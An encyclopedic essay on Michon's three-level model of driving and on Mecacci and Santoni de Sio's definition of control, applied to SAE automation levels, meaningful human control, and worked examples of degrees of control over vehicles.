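# Michon's notion of control: when a system responds to an agent's plans, manoeuvres and operations

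## Michon's three levels of driving and their use in automation

Under Michon's notion of control, a person or other agent controls a technical system if, and to the extent that, the system's behaviour responds to that agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The name is a little misleading, because the definition comes from a 2019 paper by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* offered it as a paraphrase of a model of driving published in 1985 by John Michon, a Dutch psychologist who studied road users at the University of Groningen. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, were asking who controls a dual-mode vehicle, a car that a person can drive manually or switch to an automated driving mode, and they started from traffic psychology.

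The model divides a driver's tasks into three levels. At the strategic level the driver plans the trip, at the tactical level manoeuvres among other traffic, and at the operational level steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers outside psychology use the same three terms in the industry standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Michon had a rather different problem in mind from that of the 2019 definition, though a reader who doesn't know this history could easily mistake the definition for his own thesis.

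### Driver research before 1985

Michon began his 1985 chapter by complaining that driver research seemed to have run out of new ideas. He suspected that poor ideas had led to poor funding, rather than the reverse. In his view, the field lacked ideas because the "cognitive revolution" of the previous fifteen years had hardly touched it. In that revolution, psychology moved from explaining behaviour as a set of responses to stimuli to explaining it by what happens in between: a person's goals, memory and picture of the situation, and the rules that lead from these to an action.

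The most exact models available to Michon came from control engineering. They treat the driver as a servo-mechanism, a device that measures an error and acts to reduce it. When the car drifts from the middle of the lane, the driver notices, steers against the drift, checks the remaining error and corrects again. Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, date the first serious formal models of this type to the mid-1960s and grant that they predicted lane keeping and car following fairly precisely under ideal conditions. Donges (2015), in *Driver Behavior Models*, cites much of this work, including a 1966 article on steering as a cybernetic task and his own two-level model of steering from 1978, so the idea of stacking levels existed before Michon used it. Such models cannot explain why the driver is on this road at all, or why she pulls out to pass the car in front.

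Some engineers added a switch, which they called a precognitive loop, that reset the model's parameters when a given condition held, for instance when the road surface changed from dry to icy. Michon and Kuiken point out that this has the form of an if-then rule and can therefore be seen as an early and rather trivial attempt at cognitive modelling. McKnight and Adams took a very different approach in their task analysis, completed in 1970, which broke driving down into some 1,700 elementary subtasks. Michon thought highly of it, but a list of subtasks, however complete, does not explain how a driver gets from one to the next.

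Other researchers modelled whole populations. Michon took up two of their theories in a paper for a 1988 symposium in Amsterdam, which appears in *Contributions of the Invited Speakers* by Haight, Hauer and colleagues (1988). Smeed's rule, from 1949, ties the number of road deaths $D$ in a region to its number of motor vehicles $M$ and its population $P$:

$$D = c\,(M P^2)^{1/3}$$

With the population fixed, doubling the number of vehicles raises deaths by only about 26%, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. The rule fitted many countries for many years but stopped fitting in the mid-1970s. Nobody had plausibly explained how drivers' behaviour would produce this pattern, and Michon dismissed the rule as curve fitting.

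Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis at least offered a mechanism. People tolerate some level of risk, and when better roads make driving safer, they drive more dangerously until the old level returns. Michon objected that the theory makes an unjustified inference from society to the individual. A population's accident level can hold steady even if none of its drivers regulates risk. Nor must the level hold steady when every driver does regulate risk, unless the same regulator is at work in all of them, which Michon thought implausible.

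Michon (1989), in *Explanatory Pitfalls and Rule-Based Driver Models*, traced such trouble to a confusion between two ways of explaining behaviour. A rational explanation predicts what a sensible person would do, given their goal and surroundings; for example, a driver who is late will probably speed. A functional explanation describes the processing in the driver's mind that produces the speeding. Michon argued that researchers who mix the two end up with circular explanations or with homunculi, little drivers inside the driver who do what the model was supposed to explain.

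Michon wanted functional explanations, so in 1985 he proposed using production systems, a kind of computer model that the psychologist John Anderson had developed. A production system stores many if-then rules and a record of the current goal and situation, and at each step it applies a rule whose conditions hold. For example, a driving rule might start an overtaking manoeuvre if the goal is to keep up speed, the car ahead is slower and the next lane is free. Some production systems can also learn new rules from experience. In the 1988 paper Michon made learning his test of a driver model. Simple feedback models failed this test because they hold some output constant without changing their own structure.

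People now cite the chapter mostly for the three levels, although these were not its main proposal. They seem to have outlined the task that the rules would have to cover. Michon did not treat the division as his own discovery. He and Kuiken wrote in 1992 that the driving task is "conventionally divided" into planning and navigation, manoeuvring, and vehicle control.

### The three levels and how they interact

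At the strategic level, a person decides whether, where and when to travel, by what means of transport and along which route, and weighs the time and money the trip will require. These decisions may take minutes or days, and they hold for the whole trip or a long stretch of it.

The tactical level covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning at a junction, changing lanes, and accepting or refusing a gap in oncoming traffic. A manoeuvre lasts seconds. The road and the other cars largely determine which manoeuvres are possible, but the driver's plan also affects which one they choose. A driver who means to leave at the next exit has little reason to start passing a line of lorries.

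At the operational level, the driver turns the wheel, presses a pedal or changes gear. Each takes a second or much less, and a practised driver does them automatically. A manoeuvre is made up of a series of these acts.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio summarise the relation between the layers by noting that higher levels coordinate and constrain lower ones. A more detailed picture comes from Boer and Hoedemaeker, in *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*. They built a driver model on the same three levels in order to study adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Their driver never looks for the best option at any level, only for one that is good enough. For a strategy $D_i$, such as a particular route, the model adds up what speaks for it and what speaks against it:

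$$A(D_i) = w_{EX}\,EX + w_{PL}\,PL + w_{KD}\,KD$$

$$R(D_i) = w_{RK}\,RK + w_{WL}\,WL + w_{SN}\,SN + w_{EC}\,EC$$

The benefit terms are expediency ($EX$, roughly speed and journey time), pleasure ($PL$) and the kick of driving ($KD$). The cost terms are risk ($RK$), workload ($WL$), compliance with social norms ($SN$) and economic cost ($EC$). The weights $w$ express how much each term matters to this driver, and each term is evaluated for the strategy in question. A route is good enough when $A(D_i) > R(D_i)$. Boer and Hoedemaeker use weighted sums only for demonstration, and leave it to experiments to find how drivers actually combine these terms.

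Each level in the hierarchy influences the one below it. Once the driver has chosen a route, they use a mental picture of it to predict upcoming situations and derive instructions such as "left at the next junction". At the tactical level, the driver then divides attention among operational tasks such as keeping the lane and following the car ahead.

Information also passes up from the tactical level to the strategic level. The tactical level keeps running statistics that give older events gradually less weight: average speed, how often the driver had to brake hard, how often she had to switch between tasks, and how often other drivers sounded their horns. These figures are used at the strategic level to judge whether the trip is still going well enough. This judgement needs a longer time scale than a manoeuvre does, because a single hard stop is little evidence about a route. If the trip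 falls short, the driver can change the route. If no better route exists, she can consider a wider set of manoeuvres and start looking for chances to overtake that she would otherwise ignore.

An ordinary trip shows how the three levels interact. A woman has a hospital appointment at nine. She plans to leave at a quarter past eight and take the ring road, because at that hour it is usually faster than the streets through the centre. This plan requires her to join the ring road at one junction and be in the right-hand lane before another. On the slip road she picks a gap behind a lorry (a manoeuvre), and to get into it she presses the accelerator, turns the wheel a few degrees, eases off and straightens up (operations). Two kilometres on she sees brake lights. She brakes, creeps forward, brakes again, and gives up on passing the lorry. No single stop would change her plan, but after ten minutes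 of them she thinks she will miss the appointment, so she leaves at the next exit to try the centre. If there had been no exit, she might have stayed on the ring road and started switching lanes.

The example also shows that the levels are fairly loosely coupled. The driver could have held her lane perfectly all the way to the wrong hospital, and a sound plan would not have helped her if she had braked too late.

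### "Control" in Michon's own usage

Michon developed the three levels to explain how people drive. His stated aims for the 1985 chapter were to review two decades of models, identify what a cognitive approach could keep, and sketch an alternative. He did not list defining control as an aim, and the 2019 paper gives indirect evidence that the chapter contains no definition of it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write there that it is unclear how far the three levels "should be correlated with a general notion of control", and that they find it reasonable to treat all three as modes of control. They would probably not have needed to argue for this if Michon had defined control himself.

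In the three-level scheme, "control" refers only to the lowest level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio list the driver's tasks as strategical planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational *control*, and in the 1992 paper Michon and Kuiken call the lowest level "vehicle control". On that usage, the woman on the ring road controls the car when she turns the wheel, but not when she picks the route.

The same 1992 paper also uses "control" more broadly. Michon and Kuiken rank nine ways in which an electronic assistant can support a driver, by how much "adaptive control" the assistant has. "Substitute or secondary control", which they gloss as cooperative driving, is near the top of the ranking, and "autonomous or primary control", or robot driving, is at the top. Control in this sense means how much of the driving someone or something does. This is closer to the sense that interests the philosophers,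 though Michon and Kuiken give no conditions for when a car counts as under somebody's control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took Michon's word for the bottom layer and applied it to all three layers in the definition that now bears his name.

### GIDS, the electronic co-driver

Once a task is divided into levels, one can ask who should perform each one, and Michon's later work took up this question. In 1987 he proposed to develop the intelligence for a robot driver that could pass its driving test in the year 2000. By his and Kuiken's account, the idea met with much disbelief from experts. When the European Commission launched its DRIVE programme on traffic electronics in 1988, a consortium of thirteen partners from six countries won a place in it with a more modest plan called Generic Intelligent Driver Support (GIDS). GIDS was to be an electronic co-driver that would take account of the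 driver's intentions, abilities and limits.

Michon and Kuiken rank nine forms of driver support. The first two are making information easier to see and adding information the driver lacks, such as a notice of icy patches. The next four are warning, advice, explanation and instruction, and the last three are intervention (a device that limits speed, for example), cooperative driving and robot driving. The designers of GIDS meant it to warn, advise, explain and instruct, and as a rule neither to intervene nor to take control. They made an exception for steering and braking, where a driver often has to react too quickly for a spoken warning to help. For these, the system could act through a motorised accelerator pedal and steering wheel, which Michon and Kuiken describe as close to intervention.

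The prototype had a component for each of the three levels, with a navigation system for planning, a collision avoidance system for manoeuvring, and speed and heading control for the lowest level. GIDS compared the driver's behaviour with stored descriptions of every type of event in a simplified traffic environment, which the team called the Small World. This environment contained straight roads, curves, junctions and roundabouts, with cars as the only other traffic. Each description listed variables and a range of acceptable values for each. GIDS produced a message only when a variable left its range. The message could be a beep, a spoken phrase, a pictogram, a stiffer pedal or a slight torque on the wheel. The Dialogue Controller could delay or suppress messages when the driver already had too much to do, but it still delivered sufficiently important ones, such as a message that might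 save a life.

In *Traffic and Safety*, on his website, Michon describes GIDS as a forerunner of later efforts to build smart cars. He recalls that the 1992 review committee's main worry was that the project was perhaps ten years ahead of its time, though he is not a neutral judge of that. More important for the history of the three levels, GIDS assisted the human driver at every level without replacing them at any, so nobody had to ask which tasks the driver had given up.

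### SAE J3016 and the levels of driving automation

J3016 is devoted to that question. SAE International, the engineers' association that sets many vehicle standards, first issued it in January 2014. A joint working group of SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prepared the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). That version's short reference list includes Michon's 1985 chapter.

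The central concept is the dynamic driving task, which comprises all the real-time operational and tactical functions that driving in traffic requires. SAE International tags the subtasks with Michon's terms. Steering is operational, and so are accelerating and slowing down. Planning a manoeuvre is tactical, as are signalling, sounding the horn and gesturing. Watching the road for objects and events, and responding to them, counts as both. (An early SAE summary, *Automated driving*, puts monitoring the roadway under the operational heading alone, so the border between the two levels has moved a little over the years.)

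J3016 excludes the strategic level from the driving task. None of its six levels depends on who decides whether, when and where to travel, or which waypoints to pass through. The exclusion makes sense for engineers who want to classify equipment, because a car needs the same sensors and software whoever picks the destination. But it also means that the standard has no category for the one kind of task that a passenger in a fully automated car may still perform.

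SAE International explains its levels of driving automation with a diagram of nested loops, with the operational functions in the innermost loop. Level 1 automates part of that loop, either steering or speed. Level 2 automates both, but the system can recognise and respond to only some events, and the driver must handle the rest. From Level 3 upward, the system runs both the operational and the tactical loop. Level 3 differs from Level 4 in who must respond when the system fails or reaches the limit of its operational design domain, the conditions (such as certain roads, speeds or weather) it was designed for. SAE International calls this response the fallback, and expects it from a person at Level 3 and from the system at Levels 4 and 5. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that its design domain is unlimited, meaning that the system can drive wherever and whenever a typical driver could.

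The table compares the six automation levels across the three task levels. J3016 does not assign the strategic tasks, so the strategic column shows the usual arrangement.

| SAE level | Strategic tasks (outside J3016) | Tactical tasks | Operational tasks | Who must be ready to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Nobody; the driver is already driving |
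| 1, driver assistance | Driver | Driver | System handles either steering or speed; driver handles the other | Driver, immediately and at all times |
| 2, partial driving automation | Driver | Driver | System handles steering and speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver, immediately and at all times |
| 3, conditional driving automation | User | System | System | A fallback-ready user, when the system asks or something evidently fails |
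| 4, high driving automation | Passenger, owner or fleet operator | System | System | Nobody, within the system's design domain; the system brings the car to a safe stop if need be |
| 5, full driving automation | Passenger, owner or fleet operator | System | System | Nobody, on any road and in any conditions that a typical driver could manage |

Level 3 is unusual because the person may stop supervising but must remain receptive to a request to intervene. The system need only keep driving for "at least several seconds" after making the request, and then she has to resume driving or stop the car. At Level 4 she could be asleep. If a Level 4 motorway system nears the end of the motorway and she ignores its prompt to resume driving, the system brings the car to a stable stop to lower the chance of a crash. SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition.

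In a fleet of driverless taxis, even the strategic level can be split between the passenger and the fleet operator. SAE International lists authorising each trip, including choosing its route, as a possible function of a fleet operator. The passenger would then name a destination, and the operator's software would choose the route.

J3016 also differs from Michon in a way that the shared vocabulary makes easy to miss. Michon described what drivers do, while J3016 describes the roles that a system's design gives people, whether or not they perform them. In SAE International's own example, a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops watching the road still has the role of driver while she neglects it. SAE International calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal. Even so, "driver" in J3016 is closer to the name of a duty than to a description of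 anyone's behaviour, and the table above does not show whether the person at Level 2 is paying attention.

SAE International's standard, whose guiding principles include avoiding or defining ambiguous terms, lists "control" as a deprecated term. It keeps the word in narrow compounds such as "lateral vehicle motion control", which means steering and the like. So the engineers who adopted Michon's three levels did not adopt a general notion of control.

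The April 2021 edition is the latest that SAE International lists. In August of that year, ISO published a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which its catalogue entry marks as due for revision. The core definition looks stable. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, repeats it almost word for word as the current consensus, including the exclusion of strategic functions. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, the standard began by fixing a common terminology for technical work and later expanded to recognise the roles that people play in driving automation.

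### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

Ethicists and lawyers expect more of "control" than SAE International does. *Reasons for meaningful human control* traces the term "meaningful human control" to the political and legal debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The term refers to the control people would need over such a system for it to be safe and for responsibility to be clear. Including a person somewhere in the chain of decisions may not be enough, since an operator who presses a button without understanding what will follow is involved but hardly in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed the idea into a philosophical theory. In brief, it requires a system to respond to the right human reasons, and some person to understand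 the system and their own responsibility for it.

This control should prevent responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven open with a hypothetical case in which armed drones choose their own targets and kill civilians by mistake, and a real one from 2016, in which a driver died in a crash while his car was in autonomous mode. One could blame the crash on the driver, who was supposed to watch the road, or on the manufacturer, who knew the system's limits better than he did, and each could blame the other. Writers use the term slightly differently. *Reasons for meaningful human control* describes a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, whereas Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also speak of a gap when it is merely unclear whether anyone can legitimately be held accountable. A thorough investigation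 could close the second kind of gap by finding out who knew what, but it could not close the first, because nobody was responsible.

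## The 2019 definition of control and what it implies

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio state the definition in one sentence, before they turn to meaningful human control. They call a system "under the control (in general) of an agent" if, and to the extent that, "its behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations". The next sentence covers the loss of control, which happens once the vehicle has stopped responding "to any of those levels". (The paper appeared online in November 2019 and in a journal issue in 2020, so citations may give either year.)

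The 2019 paper draws some consequences from its definition but doesn't analyse the wording. The words "responds", "or", "extent" and "any" can each be read in more than one way, and who counts as controlling a given car can depend on the reading.

### How much of the definition is Michon's

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduce the definition fairly carefully. They write that Michon's notion of control "could be then paraphrased" in this way, just after granting that the link between his three levels and control in general is unclear. They are less careful elsewhere in the paper. In the outline, they say they will recapitulate a general notion of control "developed by Michon", and in a diagram caption they call his levels of driving "levels of control".

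The 2019 definition seems to be more than a "paraphrase" of Michon. It takes the list of plans, manoeuvres and operations from him, along with the order of the levels. But Michon's model describes what a driver does, whereas the definition describes how a system behaves in relation to an "agent", which need not be human. Michon's driver performs all three kinds of task, but under the definition one kind is enough. The definition also makes control a matter of degree. None of this follows from the observation that driving has three layers. Looking back on his traffic research, Michon recalls that he was partly concerned with how to describe the various aspects of the driving task "in a coherent model", and such a model can be correct whatever one thinks control is.

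Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a possible defence, since they believe that the model represents a classic notion of control in engineering generally. If it does, it matters little whether Michon ever held that notion. But the best-known engineering notion, the servo-mechanism, is somewhat different because it involves correcting for outside forces, which the definition does not mention.

Some later researchers distinguish Michon's contribution from the 2019 paper's more accurately. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, calls Michon's work a "classical theory of the driving task" and credits the 2019 paper with connecting it to human control over automated cars.

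### What "responds" has to mean

On the weakest reading, a car responds to someone's plan if what it does matches the plan. Some wording in the literature suggests this reading. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that driving software has operational control as long as its operations and the car's behaviour are in "correspondence". In the study of Tesla users, a system satisfies the tracking condition when its behaviour "aligns with" people's reasons. For example, if a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way she finds smooth.

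However, a match between an agent's operations and a system's behaviour is not enough for control. Suppose engineers put a second computer in the boot of a self-driving car. It receives the same camera images as the computer that drives and runs the same software, but it is not connected to the steering or the brakes. Every time the car turns left, the second computer has also issued a command to turn left. The second computer does not control the car, even though its operations correspond perfectly to the car's behaviour.

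Altering the first computer's commands would change where the car goes, but altering the second computer's commands would have no effect on the car. This suggests a counterfactual reading of "responds". On this reading, a system responds to an agent's plan if it does what the agent planned and if a different plan would have changed its behaviour accordingly.

In symbols, let $x$ be the agent's actual plan and let $B(x)$ be what the system does when the agent has that plan and everything else stays the same. A match requires only that

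$$B(x) \text{ fits } x.$$

A response requires in addition that

$$B(x') \text{ fits } x' \quad \text{for the other plans } x' \text{ in some range } R.$$

The same test applies to manoeuvres and operations. For an operation, $x$ might be a turn of the wheel by ten degrees and $x'$ a turn by twenty.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say this explicitly, but they probably mean something like it. They explain the tracking condition in terms of a system that can "co-vary" its behaviour with human reasoning, which is more than a match on one occasion. They also reason counterfactually about a fatal crash in 2016, remarking that the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked early enough.

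The word "accordingly" is necessary because behaviour can depend on a person without following that person's wishes. If a taxi passenger screams and the driver swerves in alarm, the car's path depends on the scream but doesn't fit anything the passenger wanted.

The range $R$ is harder to pin down. A car wouldn't fly if its owner planned to fly, but nobody concludes from this that she lacks control of it. Presumably $R$ should include only things the vehicle can physically do. But then someone who can start and stop a tram would have complete control of it, because a tram can do very little, while someone who can start and stop a car but can't steer it would not. That seems right for a tram driver. But two people with the same score may then have very different powers, so anyone who says how far a person controls a vehicle should also give the range.

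A response does not have to be quick. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that steers away from a crater about 14 minutes after somebody on Earth intends it to, and still regard it as responsive to that intention. The delay is harmless if the crater is an hour's drive away, but the vehicle may well fall in before the signal arrives if the crater is only ten metres away. So whether the behaviour fits the intention depends on the surroundings as well as the radio link.

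### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case that tests the counterfactual reading well. He was arguing against causal theories of action, such as Donald Davidson's, which hold that a movement is an intentional action because a belief and a desire caused it in the right way. According to Speaks (2009), *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, Frankfurt complained that these theories look to earlier events for the difference between an action and a mere happening. He thought the difference lay in whether the agent guides the movement while it is going on. A defender of the causal theory can reply that the belief and the desire keep causing the movement for as long as it lasts.

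Frankfurt answers this kind of reply with the example of a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never adjusts either. Nothing he does or wants is moving the car at that moment, yet Frankfurt holds that it moves under the driver's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

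On the counterfactual reading of "responds", this driver has operational control, because if he had wanted to go slower, he would have pressed the brake and the car would have slowed down. This is more plausible than the result we get if "responds" refers only to inputs that someone actually makes. He makes no inputs, so he would then have no operational control.

That chain has two links, one from the driver's wish to his foot and one from the pedal to the wheels, and either can break. Frankfurt's two requirements exclude both failures. A driver who has fallen asleep is not prepared to intervene, even if his brakes work, and a driver whose brakes have failed is not in a position to slow the car, even if he is awake and ready to act.

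The definition by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio deals easily with the failed brakes, but the sleeping driver is harder. If he pressed the brake, the car would still slow down. Since "operations" are among the things a system can respond to, the definition, read literally, implies that the car remains under his operational control while he sleeps. One could instead ask what would happen if he wanted to slow down, but the definition puts conditions only on the system's behaviour and doesn't require the driver to be awake, attentive or able to act. Adding Frankfurt's "prepared to intervene" might well improve the definition, but it would amend it rather than interpret it.

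Frankfurt's account also covers outside forces. Carter quotes his description of purposive behaviour, whose course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces which would otherwise interfere with it. This adds a counterfactual test for compensation, in which one varies the world and keeps the agent's plan fixed, instead of varying the plan and keeping the world fixed as in the test for a response.

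A child who aims a sledge between two trees and lets go passes the test for a response but not the test for resistance to disturbance. If she had aimed elsewhere, the sledge would have gone elsewhere, but when it hits a bump, nothing brings it back on course. The coasting driver passes both tests, because he would steer back if a gust of wind pushed the car sideways. The definition mentions only the response to the agent. But if every bump diverts a car from the planned route, the car does not respond to the plan for long, so it is reasonable to count resistance to disturbance as part of the extent to which it responds.

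Frankfurt holds that compensation alone does not put the agent in charge. Carter reports Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens when the light fades. The movement is purposive, but the person does not guide it. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a rough parallel. The driver does not guide the braking and may not notice it, so on Frankfurt's account it is presumably not something she does. But under the 2019 definition it adds to her control, because it helps the car follow the course she chose and the definition does not restrict the mechanism that connects a plan to the car's behaviour.

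In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) defends an account of action that starts from control and uses Frankfurt's idea of guidance. But in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, he argues that the guidance account is incompatible with Frankfurt's own 1969 counterexample to the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In that counterexample, a person decides to do something and does it, while somebody else stands by, ready to ensure the same outcome if the person decides differently. The bystander never has to act, and Frankfurt concluded that the person is responsible despite having had no alternative. But if the person could not have changed the outcome, it is hard to see how the person was guiding it in Frankfurt's 1978 sense.

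The same difficulty can arise in a driverless taxi. Suppose a remote operator has decided that the car will go to the hospital whatever destination the passenger enters. The passenger selects the hospital, the car takes her there, and the operator does nothing. If she had selected the airport, the operator would have redirected the car to the hospital. On the counterfactual reading, the car does not respond to her plan, even though her choice produced this trip the same way it would have in any other taxi.

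That verdict seems acceptable. Although the passenger may be fully responsible for going to the hospital, it is still natural to think that the operator has the last word on where the car goes. Oddly, though, she lacks control because of an intervention that never takes place, and she could not discover this from anything that happens on the trip.

### "Or" and "any"

The "or" in the definition means that responding at one level is enough. A car that takes its passenger where she wants to go, but otherwise doesn't respond to her, is under her control because it responds to her plans. If the definition had "and" instead, she would control only a car that responded to her plans, manoeuvres and operations. That version would fit the driver in Michon's model quite well, so the "or" is perhaps the largest departure from him.

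The three levels are related. A car that responds to a competent driver's operations also responds to her manoeuvres and plans, because she can carry them out with the wheel and pedals. This depends on skill, since a learner may be able to turn the wheel but still fail to merge into traffic. Responding to plans does not imply responding to operations, because a car that accepts a destination may have no steering wheel.

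The sentence about losing control is also ambiguous. If a vehicle no longer responds "to any of those levels", this can mean that it responds to none of them or, with some strain, that it has stopped responding to at least one. On the strained reading, a driver loses control of her car as soon as she hands over the steering and can't take it back, even if the car still responds to her in every other respect.

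The sentence is better read as meaning that the vehicle responds to none of the levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduce it with "correspondingly", which suggests that it is the reverse of the definition. If control requires the vehicle to respond to only one level, then losing control requires it to respond to none of the three. The strained reading would produce a contradiction, because a passenger whose car responds to her only about the destination would both have control of it and have lost control of it.

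The better reading departs from everyday speech, however. When people say that a driver lost control on an icy bend, they mean that the car did not respond to the steering or the brakes for a few seconds, regardless of whether it still responded to her plan for the trip. Whether it responded to her plan depends on the period considered. Nothing she planned made any difference to the car during the skid, but if she recovered and drove on to her destination, the car followed her plan over the whole journey.

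### A worked example of degrees of control

The words "to the extent" make control a matter of degree, but the definition includes no method for adding up the degrees. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

A passenger rides in an automated car that has a touch screen. It also has a wheel and a brake pedal, which the software ignores. Over several weeks she changes her destination 20 times, and the car follows all 20 changes. She asks for 20 manoeuvres, such as overtaking a van or pulling in by a shop, and the car carries out 14. She also tries the wheel or the brake 20 times, without any effect. Each attempt is a small test of whether the car would behave differently if she wanted something different. Her scores at the strategic, tactical and operational levels are

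$$s_S = \frac{20}{20} = 1, \qquad s_T = \frac{14}{20} = 0.7, \qquad s_O = \frac{0}{20} = 0.$$

There are at least three simple ways to turn these into one number:

$$\max(s_S, s_T, s_O) = 1, \qquad \frac{s_S + s_T + s_O}{3} \approx 0.57, \qquad \min(s_S, s_T, s_O) = 0.$$

| Reading of the definition | What it depends on | Verdict on the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| One responsive level is enough for control | At least one score is above 0 | She controls the car |
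| She loses control when no level responds | Not all scores are 0 | She has not lost control |
| She loses control when any single level stops responding | The operational score is 0 | She has no control |
| Her degree of control is the highest score | 1 | Full control |
| Her degree of control is the average score | About 0.57 | A little over half |
| Her degree of control is the lowest score | 0 | No control |

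The wording slightly favours the highest score. In fuzzy logic, which deals with statements that can be true to a degree, a statement joined by "or" usually takes the highest value among its parts, and one joined by "and" takes the lowest. But a manual driver with scores of 1, 1 and 1 also has a highest score of 1, so under this rule the passenger has as much control of her car as the manual driver has. The phrase "to the extent" makes it hard to believe that this result was intended.

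The average separates the passenger from the driver, but it needs weights, which the definition doesn't supply. If the strategic level has a weight of 0.6, the tactical 0.3 and the operational 0.1, the passenger scores 0.81. Swapping the strategic and operational weights lowers her score to 0.31. Counting every input equally avoids an explicit choice of weights, but it gives nearly all the weight to the operational level. A real trip might involve one destination, 20 manoeuvres and 2,000 small corrections of the wheel and pedals. If the car accepted the destination and 14 of the manoeuvres but none of the corrections, it would have accepted 15 of 2,021 inputs, or less than 1%.

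The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between two people. Another passenger, whose unreliable car responds to half of her inputs at each level, would score 0.5 at all three. The passenger with the touch screen has more control than her by the highest score or the plain average, but less by the lowest score. Without a rule, the definition ranks two people only when one scores at least as high as the other at every level. The manual driver therefore has at least as much control as either passenger, but the two passengers cannot be compared.

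A score also does not show which requests the car refused. The tactical score is 0.7 whether the six refused manoeuvres were needless attempts to overtake or requests to pull over because the passenger felt ill.

### Software, general plans and several controllers

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the definition applies to both human and non-human agents, so an automated driving system can be in operational control of a car. The counterfactual reading supports this, as long as the software's commands make the difference to the car's movements. Software that chooses when to overtake also has tactical control. It can share strategic control too, since the strategic level includes choosing the route, which a navigation program often does.

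This result depends heavily on the word "agent", which the definition doesn't explain. The slope of the road also affects how Frankfurt's coasting car moves, but a slope has no plans and performs no operations, so it can't be a controller. Driving software performs operations in some sense, but it is less clear whether it has plans in the same sense as the woman who wants to reach the hospital. Someone who reserves "agent" for beings with intentions of their own would reject software as a controller without changing the rest of the definition.

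They also conclude that some intelligent systems might count as under human control just because the systems respond to the "very general strategical planning" of somebody who decides very little. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, a 2021 paper on terminology, helps to show how general such planning can be. It describes strategic tasks as determined by the user, either through direct interaction or by setting the objectives of a possible automation. A passenger who picks each road interacts directly, while one who asks for the fastest route sets an objective and leaves the choice of roads to the software.

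An objective can be much vaguer than that. Suppose someone tells her car to take her somewhere quiet by the sea. Hundreds of beaches and thousands of routes would fit this plan. The car still passes the counterfactual test, because it would have gone inland if she had asked for mountains. The vaguer the plan, the easier the test is to pass, since more kinds of behaviour fit it. Her strategic score measures how often the car does what she planned, but does not measure how much she had decided. If she asks for a quiet beach 20 times and reaches one each time, her score is 1, the same as if she had named 20 exact addresses and reached them all.

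Several agents can also control a system at once. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that Michon's model mostly concerns an individual driver's reasoning and the resulting actions on a vehicle. The definition is wider, because a car can respond to one agent's plans and another agent's operations. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may choose the destination, a fleet operator the route, and the software the manoeuvres and steering. If responding to an agent at one level is enough for that agent to have control, all three control the car.

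Two agents can even share control at the same level. Michon and Kuiken's electronic co-driver could stiffen the accelerator pedal under the driver's foot, so the car's speed could depend on both the driver and the co-driver. Two agents' shares of control also don't have to add up to 1. If two friends are in a taxi and the driver will go wherever either of them asks, the taxi responds fully to each friend's plans, provided that the other stays silent. If they ask for different places at once, the driver can follow only one request. So a test that varies one person's plan while keeping everyone else's wishes fixed can identify two full controllers without showing who would prevail if they disagreed.

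### Drivers, supervisors and passengers compared

The table applies the counterfactual reading to four people. It assumes that all of them are awake and competent, and that the equipment works.

| Person | Response to plans | Response to manoeuvres | Response to operations | Control by the highest score | Control by the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Full |
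| Supervisor of partial automation | Yes | Yes, if necessary by taking over | Yes, when she uses the wheel or pedals | Full | Full |
| Taxi passenger | Yes, through the driver | Sometimes, if the driver agrees | No | Full | None |
| Train passenger | No | No | No, apart from an emergency brake | None or very little | None |

A taxi passenger controls the taxi through the driver. If she changes her mind about the destination, the taxi changes course because the driver cooperates. The driver has control at all three levels, including the strategic one, since he could drive somewhere else. The definition still counts the passenger as a controller because it does not require a plan to reach the vehicle directly.

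Mecacci and Santoni de Sio group passengers in trains, buses and taxis together as people who plan to reach a place at a certain time without intending any particular route or speed. They add that a train or bus passenger could not determine the route or speed even if she wanted to. They do not claim that the train passenger controls the train, and on the counterfactual reading she doesn't. If she had planned to go to another city, she would have boarded another train, and this one would have run as it did. Her plan matches the train's behaviour because she fitted it to the timetable.

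On a train where pulling the emergency brake handle applies the brakes directly, the train responds to one operation by any passenger. If responding to one operation is enough for control, then everyone within reach of a handle controls the train to a small extent. By the same reasoning, a bus passenger who presses the button to request a stop has a little tactical control.

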